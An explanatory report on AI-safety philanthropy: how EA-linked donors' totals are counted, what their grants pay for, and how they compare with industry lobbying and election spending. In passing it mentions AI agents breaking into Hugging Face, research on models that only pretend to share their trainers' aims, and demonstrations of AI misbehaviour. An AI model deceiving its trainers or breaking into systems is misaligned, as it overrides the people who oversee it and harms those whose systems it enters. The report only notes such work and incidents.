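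A delay that long is unlikely, though the actual delay may well have been more than three months. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, in summer 2026 Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 184 grants for 2025 and only 46 for 2026, even though the organisation's giving was rising steeply that year. Larger grants may explain part of the drop, but delays in listing grants must explain some of it too. If half of the 2024 grants were missing in January 2025, a complete count would have reached $127 million, which still leaves $41 million unexplained.

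Grants that never reach the public list probably add less. Other donors supplied 15% of the organisation's money overall. If they had supplied the same share of its AI money, the list would have omitted about $25 million. The real amount is probably much smaller, because the largest joint fund that Berger describes, a four-year, $104 million fund, was for lead poisoning. Deliberately withheld grants are few, but nobody outside the organisation knows how large they are.

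The strongest explanation is how Open Philanthropy filed its grants. Its $168 million figure includes field-building, much of which it ran from a separate programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Berger's review places BlueDot Impact's online courses in that programme, along with career coaching, research mentorship and media production. A volunteer who counts only the entries under the AI heading will miss all of this work. The boundary between the categories is also rather arbitrary. A 2025 grant to ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work, is filed under capacity building, while the old database lists Open Philanthropy's $140,382 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps under AI.

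Longterm Wiki, citing the funder's own review, puts technical research at about $50 million in 2024. If that figure is complete, about $118 million of the $168 million went to security and field-building, which is more than the entire $104 million gap. Some of that work must already be in the volunteer's count, so not all of the $118 million can help explain the gap. The count also seems to include policy grants, which the $168 million probably leaves out. If so, removing them from the count to compare like with like would make the gap wider than $104 million.

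Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how grants are filed, and a few tens of millions from late publication. A more exact split would require recounting the 2024 entries in both programmes, excluding capacity-building grants for other risks. Totals for earlier years that rely on the AI heading alone are probably also too low because of how grants are filed, including critics' totals if they came from that heading.

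### Weiss-Blatt's billion and Buterin's tokens

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt put EA funding for work on AI existential risk at $500 million, and she later gave a total of $883 million. She said in a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarked pages, that the public data she used for both totals left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and that the true totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

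Her $500 million was a good estimate. The updated volunteer count gives $336 million for Open Philanthropy up to the end of 2023, $53 million for Tallinn's fund, $32 million for the FTX Future Fund and about $10 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. The two cryptocurrency gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bring the total to about $450 million, and the true figure was probably higher because of the filing problem. The $883 million is harder to reproduce. Adding Open Philanthropy's $168 million for 2024 brings the total to only about $620 million, so she must have used a wider definition or included more donors or later grants.

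The $665 million for Buterin's gift is the dollar value of the Shiba Inu tokens he gave to the institute in 2021. Selling a huge holding of a thinly traded token pushes its price down, so the cash from a sale can be far less than the value on paper. The volunteer count left out the $665 million and entered $25 million for cryptocurrency given to the institute, which is also the size of a grants programme the institute began in 2021. That count seems to have used the amount the institute planned to give away, while the other used the amount it had received.

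The available figures suggest that the institute has spent only part of the money. Longterm Wiki puts its 2024 expenses at $17.4 million and its revenue at $21.3 million. At that rate of spending, $665 million would last 38 years. Spending then picked up. Kindora reports that in 2025 the institute gave the $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and another $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation that has the same leadership and helps to start new AI groups.

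The 2021 programme, the 2024 expenses and these two transfers add up to about $77 million, less than an eighth of the gift. This total leaves out the institute's costs in several years, but it also counts work on dangers other than AI and money that the recipients of the two transfers may not have spent yet. Both compilers are secondary sources, and the wiki's own overview of AI safety funders has a quality score of 3 out of 100, so these amounts need checking against the institute's tax returns. Even if the true total were three times as large, most of the gift would not have been spent on AI work.

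Weiss-Blatt was right that a count of the movement's resources shouldn't ignore $665 million. A reserve that size lets an organisation plan campaigns for years without raising more money. But the reserve has not yet paid for any articles, research or lobbying, and adding it to grants already made more than doubles her 2023 total.

By November 2025, when Fortune reported her claim that these donors had put more than $1 billion into the cause, the figure had become about right even without counting the tokens, though much of the money had been given in the previous two years. Coefficient Giving's AI grants up to the end of 2025 come to about $855 million, using the volunteer count for the years before 2024 and the organisation's own totals from then on. Tallinn's fund adds about $88 million, excluding its 2024 grants, the FTX Future Fund $32 million and Buterin's gift to the Machine Intelligence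 Research Institute $4 million, for a total of roughly $980 million. Tallinn's fund has typically given $30–40 million a year recently, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so including its 2024 grants would probably bring the total to just over $1 billion.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The largest totals come from *The $43 Billion Machine* (2026), by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It claims that EA "megadonors" and people connected with Anthropic have deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It attributes $3.9 billion of grants to Coefficient Giving, which it puts at the centre of the network.

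The Bull Moose Project's $3.9 billion figure must cover every cause Coefficient Giving supports, including malaria nets, snakebite research and campaigns to get hens out of cages. In March 2026 Transformer described $37.8 billion as nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given, which implies a lifetime total of about $4 billion for all causes. In 2024 alone, according to Berger, Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends.

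If the larger 2025 figure is right, about $900 million of the $3.9 billion could have gone to AI. If the filing problem was as bad in every year before 2024 as it was in 2024, the true early total would be 2.6 times the volunteer count, and the AI share would be nearly $1.5 billion, leaving $2.4 billion for other causes. Under these assumptions, Coefficient Giving's money for causes other than AI makes up between 40% and 51% of the $5.9 billion headline total.

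The $3.9 billion may be too low as a lifetime total. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* gives $7 billion, and the Associated Press later gave more than $8 billion. Even $2 billion of giving in 2026 can't explain the difference, so the lower number probably came from the incomplete public database. The Bull Moose Project may therefore have understated the organisation's total giving while greatly overstating how much of it concerned AI.

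The other $2 billion is harder to judge, because the executive summary doesn't itemise it. The funders it names include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, neither of whom has an entry in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The summary also counts more than $611 million of political giving, $135 million of it from Moskovitz, though a donation to a presidential campaign is not a grant for AI safety.

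The $37.8 billion appears to come from a calculation in Transformer. Forbes had estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion, and each had pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer rounded each pledge down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven. Without rounding, the total is $38.3 billion. The Bull Moose Project's figure matches the rounded total exactly, which suggests that it used Transformer's number or one rounded the same way. The $43 billion in the title adds these pledges to money already given, but the pledges are revocable, and much of the pledged money may go to causes other than AI.

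The figures were described in stronger terms as they were repeated. In the group's press release, *New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, Buzzetti says EA groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The group's own summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that. The release also says the founders have pledged another $40 billion to a "fight to manipulate American public opinion", although they pledged it to charity in general. The *New York Post* then wrote that the $611 million had gone to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, although the summary counts only political giving in that sum. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *Post*'s passage and calls it deceptive.

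Pixel Envy also notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It argues that the Bull Moose Project has taken OpenAI's side in a contest with Anthropic over AI rules. Those ties are a good reason to check the project's totals, but the totals are misleading regardless of who published them.

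### How to read a total

Readers can usually interpret a published figure if they know which donors, purposes and years it covers, whether the money has been promised or paid, and whether any of it is counted twice. The table gives this information for the totals above.

| Total | Donors | Purposes | Years | Promised or paid | Risk of counting twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer count, $63.6 million | Open Philanthropy | Grants under the AI heading | 2024, incomplete | Promised | Low |
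| Coefficient Giving, $168 million | Open Philanthropy, perhaps with partner donors | Technical safety, security, field-building | 2024 | Promised | Low alone, higher when added to funds it supports |
| Weiss-Blatt, $1.1–1.5 billion | Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and possibly others | AI existential risk, plus the whole token gift | All years to date | Grants, plus a largely unspent reserve | Moderate, if the institute's own grants are also in the data |
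| Bull Moose Project, $5.9 billion | EA donors, Anthropic insiders and others | All causes, apparently including politics | All years to date | Said to be spent | Unknown |
| Bull Moose Project, $37.8 billion | Anthropic's founders | Charity of any kind | Future | Promised, and revocable | Would arise once the money passes through funds such as Coefficient Giving's |

The critics' totals depend most on which purposes are counted. If an organisation also buys vaccines, its lifetime total is almost no guide to its AI spending, so the first figure to look for is the AI share. The choice of which donors to count matters most in the early years, when leaving out Buterin's tokens cuts Weiss-Blatt's adjusted 2023 total by more than half.

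Counting promised grants distorts the totals most for recent years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions. That grant is nearly as large as Coefficient Giving's total commitments to AI safety in 2024, but Resolution will need time to hire people and spend the money. Payments are a better measure than promises for studying influence, because a grant can't affect public debate until someone has the money or can borrow against the promise of it.

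A reader can avoid counting money twice by adding up only what the original donors gave or only what the final recipients received. The second method is safer for questions about the press or public opinion because it also shows what the money bought. It takes much more work, and the volunteers who have considered it found the data hard to get.

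## What does the money pay for?

EA-linked donors give mainly to research laboratories, think tanks and training programmes. Few of their published grants pay directly for advertising, video or journalism. The share of money spent on persuading the public matters when judging the claim that these donors manufactured concern about AI, because donors who spent half their money on it would deserve far more suspicion than donors who spent a twentieth.

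### Four kinds of work

Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, or look for ways to make them reliably do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists a $3.4 million grant to UC Berkeley in June 2025 for a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. Technical research is getting more expensive, and Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top researchers.

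Some of the money pays for policy research and advocacy meant to influence governments and companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, computing power and international governance, received $11.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). The University of Oxford got about $5.4 million over four years for a programme in which students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics do the technical analysis that AI rules depend on, according to Open Philanthropy. Some grants are openly for advocacy, such as the $580,236 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Australian group Good Ancestors to press for policies against catastrophic risks in Australia.

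Field-building grants can be worth millions of dollars or only tens of thousands. A British organisation called ERA received about $2.3 million for two research fellowships and a conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $250,000 for office space and events for people working on AI safety in Toronto, and $20,000 for hackathon prizes.

Some of the money pays for work aimed at a general audience. Open Philanthropy made three grants, worth $7.3 million in total, to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt between December 2021 and May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. The grants were not specifically for videos about AI. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave more than $1 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and funds reporters.

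Many grants fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, FAR.AI plans to use its new funding to double its research staff to more than 30, start a governance team, train over 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Counting its whole Coefficient Giving grant as technical research, as a simple tally must, slightly overstates that category.

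### The largest grants

| Recipient | Amount | Year and term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | 2026, no term announced | Alignment research at a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2026, two years | Research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 2026, three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress, and new work on the economics of AI |
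| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | 2019, five years | Founding a think tank on technology and national security |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | 2025, three years | Technical research, with some governance work and training |

All five grants came from Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name. The Resolution grant is its largest ever for AI safety, and the Epoch AI grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI over the previous four years. The three grants from 2026 total at least $298 million, nearly 30% of what the funder expected to commit to AI safety that year, and all three fund research.

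The 2019 Georgetown grant was larger than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for all EA spending on AI safety that year, though it was to be paid over five years. So the largest single grant at that time was for advising government. The Georgetown centre has since become a funder itself and was one of FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025.

Resolution and Redwood do not yet appear in Coefficient Giving's public database, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A count of the 2026 database would therefore miss at least $230 million of technical research and overstate the share going to every other kind of work.

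### How much of it is meant for the public?

No major funder publishes a total for public-facing work, so an estimate must start from the titles and stated purposes of grants. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's two main lists for AI and other catastrophic risks contained 232 grants for 2025, worth $409 million. Our sample consists of 25 consecutive grants from early 2025 in Open Philanthropy's database and the ten from June in Good Ventures' list. One of the 35 has no amount listed, and the other 34 total $44.2 million.

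Each grant counts entirely toward the category that best fits its stated purpose, or the recipient's main work if the grant is for general support. A grant is public-facing only if its main product is for a general audience. Research on AI trends and their economic effects counts as policy research. The right-hand column also includes grants made to FAR.AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and ERA, bringing the sample to 37 grants, which make up about a fifth of the year's published grant money.

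| Purpose | 34 grants from the two lists | With the three larger grants added |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $10.1 million (23%) | $38.8 million (45%) |
| Policy research and advocacy | $32.0 million (72%) | $43.5 million (50%) |
| Field-building | $2.1 million (5%) | $4.4 million (5%) |
| Public-facing | None | None |
| Total | $44.2 million | $86.8 million |

The split between technical and policy research is unreliable because the FAR.AI grant alone could change it completely. The figure for field-building is certainly too low, because the sample leaves out nearly all of the capacity-building programme. That programme also pays for media projects, so the zero for public-facing work must also be wrong for the organisation as a whole.

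The low figure for Coefficient Giving counts only the Tarbell grant of a little over $1 million, which is less than 1% of the $409 million. One of the high figure's two parts is an estimate based on three sampled recipients that might spend their grants on reaching the public: Global Shield and Good Ancestors, which do advocacy, and SeedAI, which could use its general support for public events. Together they received $4.5 million, or 10% of the money in the two lists. The same share of the organisation's main AI fund, which gave $324 million in 2025, is $33 million.

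The other part comes from the organisation's call for proposals on building up the field. *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*, Grantable's copy of the call, lists three aims, one of which is to "contribute to the discourse about transformative AI" and its possible good and bad effects. If a third of the remaining $85 million went to that aim, it would add $28 million and bring the high figure to $61 million, or 15%. The real amount is probably well below that, because Global Shield and Good Ancestors mostly address governments, and the call also funds courses, events, offices and career advice.

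Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spends a larger share on campaigning. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nearly all the recipients of its $34.3 million, but usually gives the purpose only as "general support", so we have to classify the organisations rather than the grants. Three of them mainly serve a general audience: Tarbell ($783,000), the Center for Humane Technology ($468,000), and CivAI ($600,000), which demonstrates what AI can do. Together they received $1.9 million, or 5% of the total.

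We can get a high figure by adding seven groups that combine public communication with research or lobbying. The largest of their grants went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027* ($2.0 million); the AI Policy Institute, which publishes opinion polls ($1.6 million); the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1.6 million); and Palisade Research, known for its demonstrations of AI misbehaviour ($1.1 million). The others are the Center for AI Safety, its political arm, and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Counting all the money given to the ten groups brings the total to $9.8 million, or 29%. Some of that money may never be paid, because $9.7 million of the whole round was in matching pledges, which depend on the recipient finding other donors.

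The Future of Life Institute is well known for public campaigning, above all the 2023 letter that called for a pause, but it also makes research grants and lobbies governments. The available totals aren't broken down by purpose, so its spending on public campaigning can't be estimated reliably. Its expenses in 2024 were $17.4 million, which is the most it could have spent on campaigning that year. The $35 million it transferred to two other organisations in 2025 can't be classified until they spend it and report what it paid for.

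| Funder | Total considered | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409 million | Over $1 million (under 1%) | $61 million (15%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34 million | $1.9 million (5%) | $9.8 million (29%) |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | $17.4 million | No sound figure | $17.4 million (all of it) |

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund together therefore put between $3 million and $71 million into public-facing work in 2025, or between about 1% and 16% of what they gave. Even at the high end, most of their money went to other work, which suggests that frightening the public was not their main aim.

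The percentage is a poor guide to influence, though, because an open letter costs almost nothing to publish and a few million dollars can pay for a lot of video. A few percent also soon becomes a large sum when the budget more than doubles every year. If public-facing work received 5% of the $1.5 billion that EA-linked donors were expected to give in 2026, that would be $75 million, more than the high figure for these two funders in 2025.

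Some money for public-facing work doesn't appear in any published list of grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helps advise Tallinn on grants, writes one of the most widely read newsletters on AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says the newsletter exists because anonymous donors gave him generous and nearly unconditional support to "be a public intellectual". He says they never try to influence his decisions. Because the donors are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the money is EA-linked.

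### What the funders say they are looking for

Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI policy, gave the fullest account of its choices in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the EA Forum in November 2024 (lukeprog 2024). He said that the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, turned down the vast majority of the proposals it saw, and that outsiders usually guessed the reasons wrongly. It might reject a proposal because it lacked the staff or the knowledge, or because another funder would suit the project better. For example, some policy groups outside the US are better off with local donors.

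Muehlhauser explained the small amount of campaigning by saying that Open Philanthropy didn't know how large the risk from AI was, which dangers mattered most, when they might arrive or what would reduce them. It therefore put most of its money into training people and producing basic knowledge rather than promoting particular measures. He added that its AI staff spent almost no time advocating policies themselves, and that grantees often argued for different, and sometimes nearly opposite, policies. His account fits the sample above, in which advocacy is a small part of a large policy budget. But it is only a partial defence, because paying for dozens of policy groups that disagree about the remedy can still make it normal to assume there is a serious problem.

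In later comments as lukeprog, Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would kill everyone should be encouraged to say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. But he thinks "public argumentation is a small portion of the needed work", because there is a limit to what argument can achieve while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. He gives most of the credit for concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years out of public view on measures such as government AI safety institutes, the EU's code of practice for AI developers and controls on chip exports.

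That may change. Muehlhauser has since named strategic communications as one area where his team might develop a strategy and look for founders. When the organisation closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026, it announced, in a notice copied by Granted AI, that it expected to give more for governance that year and would spend more staff time finding and filling gaps itself. Estimates based on 2025 may therefore soon be out of date.

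Good work can also go without money for ordinary reasons. A group may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on one, or may have grown since its last grant. It may be waiting for an overworked grantmaker to read its file. Or it could use the money well, but less well than the weakest project Coefficient Giving already funds. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing some good proposals, even now that it has over $1 billion to commit in a year.

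The main donor's preferences also affect what gets funded. According to Muehlhauser, Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He says that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but that there were too few good proposals. Some people in the movement doubt this, and suspect that the donors' known preferences discouraged people from writing such proposals. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that more donors are needed partly to back areas and organisations outside the main donor's range.

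Tallinn more openly favours restrictions on AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and certification of data centres, as well as positive uses such as AI for healthcare. Coefficient Giving favours training programmes, but Mowshowitz, one of Tallinn's advisers, gave them low priority in 2025, partly because he expected others to fund them. He preferred groups that influence the policies of governments and AI companies. As a result, Tallinn, the smaller donor, pays for proportionally more of the campaigning, though the published record doesn't show that either organisation planned this division.

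### Did donors refuse to fund a pause?

Some of the strongest complaints about EA money come from groups that hold protests and call for AI development to stop. These groups would be obvious recipients if EA donors were trying to spread fear of AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, wrote on social media in 2023 that many EA institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with the AI companies.

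The pattern she describes holds for the largest donor, at least in the available sample, where none of the 37 grants went to a group whose main demand is a pause. Her explanation is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy had unusually close ties to AI companies, including a board seat at OpenAI until 2021, and a funder that wants to work with companies has an obvious reason not to fund protests outside their offices. But Muehlhauser has said publicly that the companies are creating enormous risks and that grantees criticise them too rarely. His stated reason for avoiding advocacy in general is uncertainty about what works, which would also lead a funder to turn down pause campaigns. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more without seeing the internal reasoning on particular applications.

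The complaint applies much less to the other donors. The Future of Life Institute itself organised the best-known call for a pause. In 2025, Tallinn's fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, though $1.4 million of that was a matching pledge. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were advisers to the fund that year. They sat on its main panel, which recommended only $46,000 of the total, and a separate panel recommended nearly all the rest.

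In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the main round recommended, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The round also led to new disputes over who should get money. The organisation that runs the process declined to forward some of its own evaluators' grant recommendations. It says it does not want to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. In October it withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements.

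A rule against inflammatory work is evidence against the idea that these donors want to buy as much public alarm as they can. But it also lets them influence how their grantees talk about AI, because campaigners who depend on this money have a financial reason to sound measured. Critics who worry about donors shaping the debate could reasonably object to that too.

### Paying for experts

Critics can fairly reply to these figures that a grant for research or training can change public opinion without paying for advertising, because it supplies the experts whom journalists quote. When agents built by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation. The findings made news around the world, yet all of Redwood's funding counts as technical research under the rule used here. Coefficient Giving describes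 Epoch AI as "a public source of truth" on AI's progress, which suggests that the funder is paying partly to inform the public.

The share of funding that goes to public-facing work measures only direct spending. Indirect influence could be much larger, and it probably builds up slowly. For example, someone who took a fellowship in 2019 may now run a research team and speak to reporters every week.

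This influence is hard to measure from grant records. If every think tank and laboratory whose staff talk to the press counted as public-facing, at least half of the sampled money would qualify, but so would most of what any foundation spends on research into climate change or public health. Such a broad definition covers both paying someone to find something out and paying them to alarm people. It matters more whether the experts would have reached different conclusions without the money, and whether their findings hold up when people who don't depend on it check them.

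The grants give only weak evidence on either point. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. If so, the funding is not conditional on a particular conclusion. But a funder that takes the risk seriously will find more promising applicants among people who agree, so the number of worried experts can grow without anyone changing their mind. Benchmarks and investigations are easier to check than forecasts, because other researchers can repeat the tests or examine the records. Readers therefore have less reason to discount Redwood's account of what the agents did than a grantee's opinion about the chance of extinction, even if the same donor paid for both.

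## How does it compare with what the AI industry and other foundations spend?

EA-linked donors will probably give about $1.5 billion in 2026. That is less than one four-hundredth of what four technology companies plan to invest that year, but about 14 times what AI companies and their allies, excluding Anthropic, spend on lobbying, elections and advocacy, according to the available figures. Neither ratio is a fair test of influence. The technology companies' investment pays for construction, and the donors mostly fund research, whereas the industry's spending on lobbying, elections and advocacy is entirely political.

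### Money for building AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally from after the first quarter, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $480 for every dollar from EA-linked donors. In 2025 the ratio was closer to 800 to one, so the donors' giving has grown faster than the companies' spending, though from a far lower base.

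The ratio supports the donors' argument that safety is neglected, but it shows very little about influence on opinion, because the companies' money buys chips and buildings, some of them for ordinary cloud computing. Politicians who want jobs and tax revenue listen to companies that invest on this scale. But the investment may have reduced the companies' support among voters, who rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

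### Lobbying

Federal lobbying is easier to track than most persuasion because US law requires companies to report it every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). The AI laboratories are still catching up with older companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, while OpenAI first passed $1 million in a quarter this year (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*).

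*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts total lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That explains why the companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but not why the total exceeds the sum of the filings, so the lower figure is safer.

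Anthropic, which asks for more regulation, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. With the third quarter added, Anthropic's total is about $5.6 million and OpenAI's is about $3.8 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the filings don't support that.

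Much of this lobbying has nothing to do with existential risk. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI's includes copyright. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted about $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter. At that rate, they would spend about $80 million in a year across all the issues they lobby on.

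### Election money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state AI laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor.

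Leading the Future said that donors had committed $140 million, but its reported spending and remaining funds add up to only about $74 million. The network spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million. The $74 million is almost exactly what Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave. Some of the promised money never arrived because Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

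The network's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First says that it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, which would be more than Leading the Future spent. Federal filings up to 20 October also show more spending by groups that want stronger safeguards, at about $39 million, than by Leading the Future, at $34 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC's count. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the $117 million that the two networks' totals imply. State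 races, running costs and transfers to other committees probably account for much of the difference. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, for example.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35% to 39%, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which the industry had wanted voters to leave to Washington.

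Both networks then pulled back. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

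Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Some of them may also not vote as its donors hope. The network backed Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the broadest state AI laws, but it also spent more than $850,000 supporting a losing Republican in Florida. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

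Meta concentrated on state politics, with better results. California Leads, which gets most of its money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million on the state's legislative races, and Meta's own committee spent $2.6 million on five Democrats, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). At least three of the five won. Almost all the candidates the new tech-backed committees favoured also won, although several Republicans on California Leads' list lost. The group says it doesn't campaign on any particular issue, so counting all its money would overstate its AI spending. But the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections, far more than these California figures.

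None of these groups was among the election's biggest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together, and the cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

### Adverts and paid creators

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the nonprofit can run adverts about issues without naming its donors. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired, as quoted by Pixel Envy, that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. At that price, a tenth of the campaign's budget would buy 200 videos. Any objection to donors paying to frighten the public about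 AI would also apply here, since the aim was to make viewers more afraid of China.

The $10 million falls within the $3 million to $71 million that Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's fund together put into public-facing work in 2025. The two sides may therefore spend similar amounts on persuading the public directly, but the range is too wide to show which spends more.

Counting ordinary product advertising could change which side spends more on persuasion. A 30-second slot at the Super Bowl in February 2026 cost about $8 million on average, several times Coefficient Giving's grant to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all advertised AI products during the game. These adverts promote software rather than a position on regulation, but they show AI as useful and friendly to an audience that no think tank reaches. Companies don't publish what they spend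 on advertising AI, so any total for the industry's spending on persuasion is too low, probably by a large amount.

### Other foundations and governments

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, jobs, education, culture and security. Most of that work concerns harms people can already see. The pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Humanity AI's grantees can make people worry about AI too, by documenting biased software or lost jobs, and a poll that measures only whether people are concerned can't separate that worry from fear of extinction.

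The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may become a much larger funder. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against possible harm from AI. It did not say when it would spend the money or how it would divide it between the two. The following March it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. If a fifth of that $1 billion went to AI resilience, that would be twice what Humanity AI spends in an average year.

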